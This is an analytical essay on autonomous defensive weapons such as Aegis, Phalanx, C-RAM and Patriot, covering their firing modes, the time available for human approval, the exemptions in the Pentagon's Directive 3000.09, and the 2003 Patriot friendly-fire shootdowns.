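# The Exception for Autonomous Defensive Weapons such as Aegis and C-RAM

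## How Aegis, C-RAM and similar weapons fire without a human decision for each shot

Some weapons can shoot down incoming missiles, rockets and shells without waiting for a person to approve each shot. Aegis, which controls the weapons on more than eighty US Navy warships, has a mode that does this, as does Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on the warships of about 25 navies. Many people who want strict limits on autonomous weapons accept these and similar systems because the attack can arrive faster than anyone can decide, the target is an object, and a crew stands by to stop the firing. The argument from speed is strong for fast missiles and large salvos but weaker for a single slow missile or a mortar round. The American C-RAM (counter-rocket, artillery and mortar system), a standard example in this debate, waits for a person to press a button before it fires.

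Navies and armies built these weapons to defend against guided missiles. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, explains why in *Army of None* (2018). A defender could survive a barrage of unguided bombs and shells, he writes, because most of them would miss. Homing missiles mostly hit, so the defender has to shoot them down, and the attacker can then launch a saturation attack, firing so many at once that the defenders cannot keep up. The US Navy introduced Phalanx in 1980 and Aegis in 1983, so automatic fire of this kind is more than forty years old.

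### Who selects the target and who can stop the shot

The most widely used definitions come from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also known as Directive 3000.09. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets with no further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A missile that homes in on an aircraft by itself is still semi-autonomous if the pilot chose the aircraft. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system selects its own targets, but an operator can end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

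Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, describe the same distinctions in terms of a loop. A semi-autonomous weapon has a human in the loop, and a supervised one has a human on the loop. A third kind has the human out of the loop, so nobody can intervene. Their example of this kind is the Israeli Harpy, a drone that circles over a wide area looking for enemy radars and dives on any it finds.

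Whether an officer has selected the targets depends on what counts as a specific group. The Pentagon counts a particular flight of enemy aircraft as a specific group, but not a model of aircraft. So an officer who orders the crew to shoot down the four missiles on the screen has selected the targets. If the officer instead sets the computer to shoot down any low, fast object heading for the ship, the officer has approved a rule that the computer applies to whatever appears.

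What a weapon can do matters, but so does how its owner chooses to use it. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the arms company Anduril's Altius drones, which can carry out a whole mission alone but whose operators reportedly approve each strike. Aegis and C-RAM show the same gap between capability and use.

### Aegis

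An Aegis engagement starts when the ship's radar detects an object. The computer builds a "track", a running record of the object's position, height and speed. The crew and computer then classify the object using evidence such as its speed, its height and any reply to an electronic challenge known as identification friend or foe (IFF). They rank the tracks by the danger each poses, work out a firing solution, launch, and check the radar to see whether the target is gone or they need to fire another missile.

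How much of this the crew leave to the central computer, Command and Decision, depends on the setting. Scharre describes four:

- **Manual.** The crew work through the engagement of each track themselves.
- **Semi-Auto.** The computer produces part of the firing solution, and a person decides whether to fire.
- **Auto SM.** The computer does more of the work, but a person must still act before anything launches, despite the name.
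- **Auto-Special.** The computer fires at any track that meets its criteria. The crew can stop it, but it does not wait for them.

Aegis meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon only in its Auto-Special setting. A ship can use different settings for different kinds of threat, which the crew assigns by writing rules that the Navy calls doctrine statements. A captain might use Auto SM against aircraft, so that a person has to act before the ship fires a missile, and Auto-Special against cruise missiles, which give less warning.

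The ship's officers and senior enlisted sailors start drafting these statements months before a deployment, using intelligence about the region, and the captain approves them. A destroyer bound for the Persian Gulf may carry different rules from one bound for the Western Pacific. On arrival, the crew test the rules against the traffic around them to see whether anything in peacetime would trigger a launch. They keep one set of rules for ordinary conditions and another that the captain can switch on with a single button during a saturation attack. Only the captain, or a watch officer the captain has authorized in writing, may activate doctrine.

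The crew can run those tests safely because of the Fire Inhibit Switch, which uses a key and can physically disconnect the computer from the weapons. When the key is removed or turned to red, no voltage can reach the launchers, whatever the software does. The weapons are live once an officer turns the key to green.

Scharre watched a crew go through the settings in a simulator at the Navy's Aegis training centre in Dahlgren, Virginia. In manual, the crew identified the threat and launched in well under a minute. Semi-Auto cut the time by more than half. In Auto-Special, the crew started with the key on red. The missile launched a few seconds after the officer turned the key to green, and the officer immediately turned it back. In a final Auto-Special run, the crew let the computer fire a missile and then destroyed it in flight.

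That was a drill with one target, in front of a visitor, so it is weak evidence of how a tired crew would do in a real attack. It does show that "automatic" covers less than one might think. Captain Pete Galluch, who ran the centre, told Scharre that he was comfortable sailing for months with no doctrine active, and that manual control works well against one or two threats. He worried about a watch team of ten or twelve people fighting small boats and launching a helicopter when cruise missiles arrive from several directions. At that point, he said, "you can miss things coming in."

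### Phalanx and C-RAM

Phalanx is a last-ditch weapon against whatever gets past the ship's missiles. The mount carries a six-barrelled 20 mm gun and its own radars, so it can carry out every step itself, from search to checking for a kill. It does much less classification than Aegis. Scharre writes that the people who run such defences set rules in advance about which threats to engage, and that the rules can differ by direction, angle and speed. Roughly, Phalanx treats an object as a target if it is getting closer, its speed is within set limits, and its path would carry it into the ship. It does not check for an IFF reply.

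The gun then aims at the point where the target will be when the shells arrive. Its radar tracks both the shells and the target, and the computer uses the gap between them to correct the aim during the burst. When the target breaks up or no longer passes the tests, the gun moves on to the next target.

The operator makes the main decision earlier, when choosing the mode. According to Horowitz (2016), a human operator normally identifies the target, but many versions of these close-in guns also have an automatic mode. In that mode, the operator can hold fire beforehand or cease fire during a burst. The operator cannot call back a fired shell, whereas the Aegis crew was able to destroy its own missile in flight.

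C-RAM puts the Phalanx gun on land to protect bases from rockets, artillery shells and mortar bombs. A network of radars finds and tracks each incoming round. Because a shell or mortar bomb has no engine and does not steer, a short stretch of its path is enough to predict where it will land. Friendly aircraft also fly over American air bases, so the computer draws a "Do Not Engage Sector" around each aircraft, and the gun will not fire into it.

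The US runs C-RAM with a human in the loop, so a person still authorises each engagement. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a 2016 report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Scharre quotes a C-RAM operator on the job. Operators do not aim the gun. They check that the target is a rocket or mortar round and that no friendly aircraft is in the way, then press a button that authorises the gun to track and destroy it. *Minotaurs Not Centaurs*, a critique of Scharre's ideas about human-machine teams, likewise reports that C-RAM could engage targets without human supervision, but that current doctrine requires a person to authorise each one to reduce the risk of hitting friendly forces. At least 30 countries have similar defences with modes that do not require a person to authorise each target.

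### The time budget

Whether a person could approve every shot depends on how much warning there is. For a ship facing a missile that skims the waves, the curve of the Earth sets the limit, because the radar cannot see the missile until it comes over the horizon. A standard approximation gives the distance in kilometres:

d ≈ 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

Here h₁ is the height of the radar and h₂ the height of the missile, both in metres. With the radar at 20 m and the missile at 5 m, d is 4.12 × (4.47 + 2.24), or about 27.6 km. A missile at 300 m/s, a little below the speed of sound, covers that distance in 92 seconds, and one at 900 m/s covers it in 31 seconds. These are the best cases for a ship on its own, because they assume its radar detects the missile as soon as it comes over the horizon. A radar on an aircraft overhead would detect it much sooner.

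The same division works for the gun. Without air resistance, a mortar round fired at 200 m/s and 60 degrees would land 3.5 km away after 35 seconds. It would be within reach of a gun beside the impact point for only the last part of its flight. The table also includes a rocket fired at a tank, because some tanks carry small automatic defences.

| Threat | Where the clock starts | Time to impact |
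|---|---|---|
| Missile at 300 m/s | Radar horizon, 27.6 km | 92 s |
| Missile at 900 m/s | Radar horizon, 27.6 km | 31 s |
| Missile at 300 m/s | Gun range, 1 to 2 km | 3 to 7 s |
| Missile at 900 m/s | Gun range, 1 to 2 km | 1 to 2 s |
| Mortar round | Launch, 3.5 km | 35 s |
| Mortar round | Gun range, 1 to 2 km | 6 to 14 s |
| Anti-tank rocket at 200 m/s | Launch, 200 m | 1 s |

To apply the Aegis drill to the missiles in the first two rows, we assume that a manual launch takes 45 seconds and a Semi-Auto launch takes 20, which fits what Scharre saw, and that the interceptor averages 1,000 m/s. With a manual launch, the interceptor would meet the slower missile about 11 km from the ship. If it missed, 36 seconds would remain before impact, too few for a second manual launch at the same pace. Manual control would fail against the faster missile, which would hit the ship 14 seconds before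 the crew were ready to fire. Semi-Auto would still allow one attempt, with the intercept about 5 km from the ship.

So a crew can still have time to approve fire against a single fast missile, but the number arriving together matters more. If a crew needed only ten seconds per missile and took them one after another, they could deal with about eight of the slower kind arriving together, but only two of the faster kind. They can handle more by approving fire against a whole salvo with one decision, which still counts as semi-autonomous if they have selected that particular group. This stops working when missiles come from different directions at different times, mixed in with other traffic. Galluch makes the case for Auto-Special on these grounds, and the arithmetic supports him.

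An officer can approve an incoming missile as a target for the gun long before it comes within 2 km if the ship's radars have followed it since it crossed the horizon. If the missile has slipped past the outer defences or appeared late, there are between one and seven seconds to stop it, and the shells need more than a second of that to reach it. That leaves too little time for anyone to check the track and make a considered decision.

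A mortar round is an easier case than the debate suggests, because it is in the air for 21 to 29 seconds before the gun can reach it. Even after the radar has taken several seconds to build a track, American C-RAM crews have time to look at a screen and press a button, and they do. *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls for a default pause of five seconds for human review before lethal decisions. It exempts C-RAM, tank defences and other intercepts of incoming weapons because physics determines how much time is available. The exemption is plainly right for tank defences but unnecessary for a lone mortar round, though a barrage of rockets fired from close by could leave too little time for the pause.

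When operators cannot approve each shot, they can still veto the weapon's fire, but this veto has limits. Scharre and Horowitz accept that operators may be too late to prevent a wrong shot, but say they can stop further ones. They add that the crews are on the same ship or base as the weapon, so they can disable it by hand if the software stops responding. Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, was more sceptical in 2013. He warned that a supervisor may have neither the time nor the information to override a machine, which in practice leaves humans out of the loop. He is right about individual shots from a tank defence that has one second to act, where the crew's real choice is whether to switch the system on. The veto is much more useful on Aegis, since the officer has a hand on the key and can destroy a missile already in flight.

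### How many countries have such weapons

In a February 2015 paper, Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries that "employ or have in development" at least one such weapon, and this is the figure usually cited. Some of the 30 may not have had one in service at the time. Scharre and Horowitz name all 30, among them China, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. They also list 25 navies that operate Phalanx, eight countries that operate the Dutch-made Goalkeeper gun and six that operate Aegis.

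Later versions drop that qualification. In *Army of None* Scharre writes that at least thirty nations use such systems, and *Meet the New Robot Army* (The Wall Street Journal, 2018) gives the figure as "more than 30". Both figures seem to repeat the 2015 count rather than come from a new survey. The number is probably higher now, because Romania, Sweden and Ukraine, which are not on the 2015 list, have since received Patriot, an American land-based missile defence system that also has an automatic mode.

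## What the Pentagon's directive exempts, in 2012 and since 2023

The United States made its own version of the exception official in 2012 with Directive 3000.09. The directive requires three of the Pentagon's most senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before the military develops it and again before it enters service, but it exempts supervised weapons that defend people against fast or massed attacks. In 2012 the exemption covered weapons on the same ship or base as the people they protected. Since 2023 it has also covered weapons located elsewhere and weapons that protect uncrewed ships and vehicles. Exempt weapons still have to pass ordinary testing and legal checks.

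### Senior review

The under secretary of defense for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, are approvers at both stages. The third approver is the under secretary for research and engineering before formal development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding. Under the 2012 directive, the third approver at both stages was a single under secretary for acquisition, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs was an approver instead of the vice chairman.

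Formal development starts fairly late, at "Milestone B" in a major programme, when engineering development begins, and after the preliminary design review in smaller ones. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon's office for emerging capabilities policy in 2023, told reporters that the directive does not cover the science and technology phase, according to Breaking Defense. A laboratory can therefore build and test an autonomous weapon before anyone has to ask for approval.

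At the first stage, reviewers examine the design and plans to check that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", that the weapon will finish each engagement within the intended time and area or else stop, and that the design accounts for the risk to things it is not meant to hit. They also want a test plan and a preliminary legal review. At the second stage, they look for test results and a finished legal review. Since 2023, an approved weapon has had to go through both stages again if its algorithms, targets or operating environment change substantially. In *NOTEWORTHY*, his annotated copy of the directive for CNAS, Scharre (2023) calls this addition "particularly consequential".

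In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review. The 2012 text listed the three reviewers who could request a waiver with "and" between them. The current text uses "or", and Scharre points out that one official can now make the request without the others' agreement. The 2012 waiver could not set aside the legal review. The current waiver clause has no such limit, but a separate paragraph, which the waiver does not cover, requires the armed services to conduct a legal review of every autonomous weapon they buy.

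### The four exemptions

Phalanx and Aegis entered service about thirty years before the directive, so they never went through senior review as new weapons. The exemptions affect their upgrades and successors, and how commanders may use them. The Department of Defense's 2023 text lists four exemptions, and a weapon needs to meet only one to be exempt.

The first exemption covers semi-autonomous weapons, as long as the Pentagon does not intend them to work autonomously in any mode. Scharre comments that any weapon with an autonomous mode must go through review, and he gives Aegis and Patriot as examples. In practice, Aegis fails this exemption because of its Auto-Special setting but qualifies under the exemption for supervised defensive weapons. Not every new version of Aegis therefore has to go to the three officials, though Scharre's comment, read alone, would suggest that it does.

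The 2012 version instead required a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle to be designed so that it would not start choosing its own targets if it lost contact with its operator. The Pentagon dropped that requirement in 2023, although a weapon designed to choose its own targets after losing contact would now count as having an autonomous mode.

It can be hard to tell whether an operator has selected a target group. Just Security gives the hypothetical example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones at a particular formation of tanks, which has scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt for individual tanks, it is unclear whether anyone selected those tanks. An air defence crew could face the same problem if they approve fire against four missiles and a fifth appears behind the first four.

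#### Supervised weapons that defend people

The second exemption is the one that matters most for Aegis and C-RAM. To qualify, a weapon must meet all of these conditions:

- An operator can step in and end its engagements.
- It selects and engages only materiel targets, meaning equipment and not people.
- It is for local defence, to intercept an attempted time-critical or saturation attack.
- It protects an installation with people in it, or a ship, vehicle or aircraft with people aboard.

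The 2012 text allowed any target except humans, while the current one allows "materiel targets". Scharre thinks the substance is the same, and he is right about missiles, which both texts allow, and people on foot, whom both exclude. Both can also be read to allow automatic fire at a piloted aircraft, since the aircraft is equipment, and Scharre lists aircraft among the permitted targets.

Neither version of the directive defines "local", "time-critical" or "saturation". Neither limits the exemption to attacks that leave a person no time to decide, although that lack of time is the usual argument for it. C-RAM crews have time to approve fire at a lone mortar round, but the Pentagon could reasonably call a mortar attack time-critical and let the gun fire automatically without senior review.

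The larger change in 2023 added "networked defense", in which the weapon is not on the base or vehicle it protects. The 2012 exemption covered only "onboard" defence of crewed platforms, and Scharre reads its clause on installations as also requiring the weapon to be where the people are. He explains that somebody could then walk over and shut the weapon down if it malfunctioned, a safeguard he and Horowitz had relied on in 2015. A weapon can now qualify without this safeguard, and the directive sets no limit on how far away the weapon may be.

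Under the directive's definition, a supervised weapon, even a remote one, must be designed so that operators can end an engagement when the system fails. The listed causes of failure include jamming and degraded communications. On a plain reading, a remote gun should not qualify if its only stop command travels over a link that an enemy could jam. Its designer has to show that a backup way to stop it works, whereas a crew beside the gun can cut its power.

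#### Uncrewed vehicles, and jamming

The third exemption is new and covers supervised weapons that engage materiel targets to defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations. Scharre notes that it omits the words "for local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks". A supervised weapon protecting an uncrewed ship would therefore still be exempt if it fired automatically at a slow boat that an operator had several minutes to consider.

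It is odd that the Pentagon attached the stricter condition to ships with sailors aboard, because the case for automatic fire is strongest when sailors will die if the ship waits. Scharre calls the omission interesting but does not explain it. Perhaps the drafters thought that an uncrewed ship needs protection from boarding or capture, which may come slowly, but they could have written that into the directive.

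The fourth exemption covers weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some kinds of electronic jamming. No operator has to supervise these weapons. The exemption has hardly changed since 2012.

### What an exempt weapon still owes

Exempt weapons don't need the senior approvals, but the directive's other rules still apply. The armed services must test the weapons' hardware and software under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts, and test again after changes. They must also train and certify the operators. The controls must make clear which actions are the operator's and which are the weapon's. Since 2023 the weapon must also keep its engagements within the area the commander intended, whereas the 2012 text required only a time limit. Commanders and operators remain bound by the law of war and their rules of engagement.

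The requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" also applies, and it is compatible with automatic fire. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the phrase refers to human decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not to manual control of it. An Aegis captain who approves the firing rules before a deployment and decides when to switch them on exercises this kind of judgment. The phrase is so flexible, though, that it is hard to name a supervised weapon that would clearly fail the requirement.

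The Pentagon softened some of these duties in 2023. Testing previously had to "ensure" that a weapon would work as expected, and now it has to "provide sufficient confidence" that it will. Under a new passage, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission. The new wording is more accurate, because no test can guarantee that a missile defence will never make a mistake, but it also lets the Pentagon decide how many mistakes are acceptable.

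Another change made the rules stricter by requiring officials to record in writing why a weapon is exempt, before formal development and again before fielding. Scharre writes that the old purchasing process had no "box to check", so a weapon that needed senior review could have missed it because nobody asked whether it was required. The directive does not require officials to publish this record or send it to Congress.

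The exemption also depends on how the military intends to use the weapon. A base commander who wanted to reset an air defence gun to fire automatically at people on the ground would need senior approval first, even if the gun had been exempt for years.

*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) covers an October report by a congressional watchdog on Pentagon weapons and other projects that use AI. Officials said these projects do not always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines. This is a reason not to assume that an exempt weapon has met every requirement, but it does not show that any air defence system has fallen short.

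### Four weapons under both versions

The table applies the two texts to four weapons, with a variation on two of them.

| Weapon and use | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| C-RAM gun defending a staffed base | Exempt | Exempt, even if the gun stands elsewhere |
| Aegis on a crewed destroyer, defending that ship | Exempt | Exempt |
| Aegis on a crewed destroyer, firing automatically to defend another crewed ship | Senior review, on a strict reading | Exempt |
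| Aegis on an uncrewed ship, defending that ship | Senior review | Exempt, whatever the speed of the attack |
| Perimeter gun that selects people by itself | Senior review | Senior review |
| Perimeter gun whose operator selects each person | Exempt | Exempt, if the Pentagon intends no autonomous mode |

American crews use the C-RAM gun as a semi-autonomous weapon. If the Army let it fire automatically at a staffed base, it would still be exempt from senior review, because it would be defending a place with people in it against rockets and mortar rounds, which count as materiel. A gun guarding an unstaffed radar station would need review under both the 2012 and 2023 versions, but the 2023 version exempts the same gun if it guards an uncrewed boat.

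Both versions of the directive exempt Aegis's Auto-Special setting when a crewed destroyer uses it to defend itself. For ships, the 2012 version exempted only "onboard defense", which seems to mean a ship defending itself. The 2023 version also exempts networked defense, so it covers a destroyer protecting another ship, such as an aircraft carrier.

Before 2023, the Navy would have needed senior approval to put the same system on an uncrewed ship. Scharre confirms that it no longer does. If the ship fires to protect a crewed carrier, the attack must be time-critical or a saturation attack. That condition doesn't apply when the ship is protecting itself. In either case, an operator must be able to stop the weapon, so a ship that kept firing with nobody able to intervene would need senior review.

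Neither the 2012 nor the 2023 version of the directive exempts a perimeter gun from senior review if it selects people as targets by itself, even to defend a base under sudden attack and even with a guard watching. If a guard selects each person instead, the gun is semi-autonomous and does not need that review. The Pentagon has not banned the automatic version. The three officials could approve it, or the deputy secretary could waive their review.

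### The objection to the waiver

Human Rights Watch, which reviewed the 2023 directive with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, lists the waiver among the directive's "significant loopholes". It wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and objects that the Pentagon can instead approve them, or skip the review in an emergency. It is much less critical of defensive weapons and accepts that the exception for intercepting attacks on people "may be legitimate", although it wrongly calls the exempt weapons semi-autonomous.

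The waiver matters mainly for weapons just outside the exemption, such as the perimeter gun, because in an emergency it lets a single official remove the review, which is the main extra check on them. Aegis and C-RAM do not need the review, so the waiver matters little for them.

Human Rights Watch also criticises the new definition of an unintended engagement. The 2012 definition covered force that damaged people or objects the operators had not meant to target, while the new one covers force used "against" them. The group fears that the Pentagon will ignore indirect harm to civilians, but an official told it that the change was meant to broaden the definition. This criticism is weaker than the one about the waiver, because both definitions expressly include unacceptable collateral damage.

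Very little is known about how senior review works in practice. Human Rights Watch quotes a Pentagon spokesperson who said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. It also cites a Congressional Research Service report, first issued that year and updated in November 2022, according to which no weapon was known to have done so. When civil society groups asked again in January 2023, an official declined to discuss individual weapons. If the spokesperson was right, nobody had needed a waiver by 2019 either, and for at least its first six years the directive worked mainly by sorting weapons into exempt groups. The public record doesn't show whether the services avoided projects that would have needed approval or interpreted the exemptions broadly.

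The Pentagon replies that the directive was never meant as a ban. According to Breaking Defense, Horowitz told reporters in 2023 that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" and sets requirements instead. The Congressional Research Service likewise corrects news reports that American policy forbids lethal autonomous weapons. Both are right about the text, but they concede Human Rights Watch's point, and the real disagreement is over whether to ban weapons that target people. Scharre and Horowitz are not neutral sources, since each worked on a version of the directive.

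### What Congress must be told, and the overdue update

Congress has responded mainly by asking for information. The defense act for 2024 requires the secretary of defense to report and explain any change to the directive within 30 days. The 2025 act requires a yearly report, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Section 1061 of the 2026 act requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver. This partly answers the objection about loopholes, but a weapon that officials classify as exempt needs no waiver. If they exempted a weapon by reading "time-critical" generously, Section 1061 would not require them to notify Congress.

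The directive may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, dated 5 June 2026, orders the Pentagon to update it within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The 2012 text already had to be reissued, cancelled or certified as current within five years, so only the yearly pace is new, although CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes the order as the directive's first fixed revision cycle. As of early December, no replacement had appeared in public, and the 2023 exemptions remain the published rules.

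The memorandum does not mention defensive weapons. It calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", which could mean more exemptions. It also calls for AI that people can monitor and correct, which fits the existing requirement for an operator who can step in.

NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask what the Pentagon was considering. A defence official told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". The exemption for supervised weapons shows that this is wrong if it means a person approves each target.

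The Senate's draft of the 2027 defense act would turn some of these rules into law. According to NOTUS, it would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", which it does not define. It would also require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its safety tests with Congress. The incident reports would be more useful for judging defensive weapons, because they could show how often such weapons fire at the wrong target. The draft had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS described it in June, and the House would have to agree to the same text.

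Hegseth is pushing for faster approval of weapons that shoot down drones. Under a memo of 5 November, officials must record any delay or refusal of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Legal reviews continue and still go to the Pentagon's general counsel. But a supervised gun that protects a staffed base from a drone attack will usually be exempt from senior review, so the ordinary approvals Hegseth wants to speed up are the main check on it.

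## Scharre's argument in "Army of None" and the record of accidents

Scharre led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, and *Army of None* gives reasons for treating supervised defensive weapons as a separate class. These weapons face attacks too fast for human decisions, they fire at objects, their use is narrow, and a crew nearby can shut them down. The accidents on record support these reasons only in part. Between 1988 and 2024, American air defences shot down four friendly or civilian aircraft, killing 293 people. A person ordered the shot in three cases, and the weapon fired automatically in the other. Each time, someone could have stopped the engagement but believed the threat was real.

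### The reasons for a separate class

In chapter 6, Scharre discloses his part in the directive and describes its exemptions as a "green light" for kinds of autonomy already in wide use. So the exemption began as a description of existing practice. Chapter 3 gives most of the reasons why that practice might be acceptable.

Scharre starts with the lack of time to respond to a salvo attack. In chapter 6, Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer under President Obama, tells him about serving in an air defence unit whose Hawk missiles had an automatic mode. The unit never used it, but Kendall could imagine an extreme situation in which nothing else would be fast enough.

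The other reasons in chapter 3 concern how militaries have used these weapons so far. They generally aim them at objects such as missiles, rockets and aircraft, and use them only for the immediate defence of vehicles and bases with people in them. The people supervising a weapon are also close enough, "in principle", to disable it by hand.

In chapter 12, Scharre argues that autonomous weapons should be judged by how much damage they could do before a person can step in, not by whether they make fewer mistakes than a person. The number of wrong shots is roughly the time the crew needs to notice and stop the error, divided by the time between shots. If a launcher fires every five seconds and its crew needs twenty seconds to stop it, it would fire about four wrong shots. With no crew, it could keep firing until it ran out of missiles. Scharre accepts that Aegis has more freedom to search for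 targets than a homing missile does, but he thinks the crew's control makes up for it, and he compares Aegis to a dangerous dog on a tight leash.

Scharre warns in chapter 9 that people may find it harder to intervene with a supervised weapon than with a semi-autonomous one, because the supervised weapon does not wait for human input. He concludes in chapter 10 that good procedures make accidents rarer but never rule them out, and in chapter 12 that anyone who uses autonomous weapons has to accept that risk.

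### The two Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot can wait for its crew to approve a launch or fire by itself, and the crew can choose a different mode for each kind of threat. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its job was to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the secretary of defense, notes that Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft, but it could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

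Before dawn on 23 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. Its flight path met the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the Patriot crew's screen showed one coming straight at them. The battery received no response to its IFF query. The crew fired, killing both airmen. Under the directive, this was a semi-autonomous use of the weapon because people chose to fire at that particular target.

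The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found many contributory causes. The computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered missiles from around the world, although the crew needed to recognise only those Iraq might fire. The crew had trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio through a nearby battery and could not see the wider air picture. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working alone, not that the weapon fired by itself.

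Scharre's account in chapter 9 makes the crew's position look more hopeless than the inquiry does. He writes that the crew had seconds to decide, but the Ministry of Defence puts it at about one minute and adds that the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft if they had waited, because its flight path was changing. He also writes that the battery could not have read the Tornado's IFF signal because nobody had loaded the codes. That was true of one unencrypted mode, but the battery's equipment for the encrypted mode was working, and a reply in that mode would have prevented the launch. Lack of time therefore explains less of this accident than the crew's training does. US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*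 (2004).

The Army then required crews to approve any shot at an anti-radiation missile and to keep their launchers on standby, so that Patriot could track targets but not fire. The automatic mode stayed on for ballistic missiles.

On 2 April, a battery on the road to Baghdad detected a ballistic missile that did not exist. Scharre thinks that Patriot radars, which stood in an unusual line along the road, were probably interfering with each other. According to *Patriot Wars* (2017) by John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who led the Army's own study of the shootdowns, an officer at the battalion's command post then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready". The officer meant only that the batteries should prepare, but a ready launcher in automatic mode fires at once. Two missiles flew towards the false track, and their seekers found a US Navy F/A-18 nearby. The missiles killed its pilot,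 Lieutenant Nathan White. His IFF was working, and the Patriot radar had correctly shown his jet as an aircraft.

The Defense Science Board gives a slightly different account, in which Patriot had classified the jet itself as a ballistic missile, but it warns that the data are often insufficient to determine the exact causes. In both accounts, a precaution meant to give people a second look caused an order to prepare to have the effect of an order to fire.

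Scharre writes that nobody was found to be at fault in either shootdown. His account of the F/A-18 leaves out an Army board's recommendation, reported by Hawley, to reprimand the officer on the grounds that there was enough evidence to abort the missiles in flight. Hawley thinks the board was judging with hindsight. Ricks (2004), in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, also reports that the military inquiry traced the shootdown to operators at two batteries and a command post.

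### How the Patriot crews came to trust the machine

Army researchers blamed automation bias, which they defined as "unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation". Hawley traces it back over two decades. Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where a mistaken shot would have mattered little in a nuclear war. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where there is more air traffic and more that can cause computer errors, and Hawley's early studies found its automatic mode unsuitable against aircraft. When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army told crews not to use that mode.

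In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews used the automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles, and the Army was so pleased with it that it began to rely on it. Hawley argued for caution in 1992 but, by his own account, without success. Meanwhile, crews were losing the skills they would need to catch the computer's mistakes. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that twelve years of training focused on ballistic missiles had weakened some of the crews' awareness of other air traffic.

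Patriot killed the Tornado's crew after mistaking their aircraft for an anti-radiation missile. According to Scharre, the Army knew from operational tests that this could happen, but did not correct the problem or include it in operators' training. The directive's testing rules also apply to exempt weapons, but they would not have helped unless somebody had acted on the results.

### Why a rare error became likely

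Patriot performed well against ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board counts nine that threatened areas Patriot was protecting. Patriot engaged all nine, with eight successes and one probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage. Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile.

The coalition had about 60 Patriot fire units, up to 40 of them American and 22 from its allies. If each unit had seen each flight once, that would make 41,000 × 60, or 2.46 million, observations of friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board says only that the possible number was "in the millions". Suppose it was two million, and that Patriot wrongly engages a friendly aircraft once in every million observations:

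expected errors = 2,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 2

If the errors are independent, the chance of getting through the war without one is e⁻², or about 14 percent. The one-in-a-million rate is only an illustration, so its match with the two actual shootdowns doesn't confirm it. The errors probably weren't fully independent, because every battery with the same bad criteria would tend to make the same mistake.

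Even at that tiny rate, a large share of the shots were wrong because there were so few real targets. Two of Patriot's eleven engagements, or 18 percent, hit friendly aircraft. Scharre gives 25 percent, but he includes an incident in which an American F-16 fired at a Patriot radar and Patriot did not fire.

A better computer could reduce the number of errors, but bringing the expected number down to 0.1 over the same two million observations would take an error rate of one in 20 million. The Army would also find it hard to confirm that it had achieved this rate. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below even one in a million, testers would need about three million observations without an error, more than the whole Iraq campaign produced on the estimate above. Simulations can generate that many observations, but only of situations that the testers have thought of.

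Reducing the exposure is easier. If a weapon can fire by itself for only one hour in 24, and traffic is spread evenly over the day, the expected number of errors falls from two to 0.08. The real gain would be smaller, since crews switch to automatic fire during attacks, when friendly fighters are also likely to be in the air. Even so, narrow use, at least in time, is the best supported of Scharre's reasons. It would have helped White but not the Tornado's crew, because operators approved the shot that hit the Tornado.

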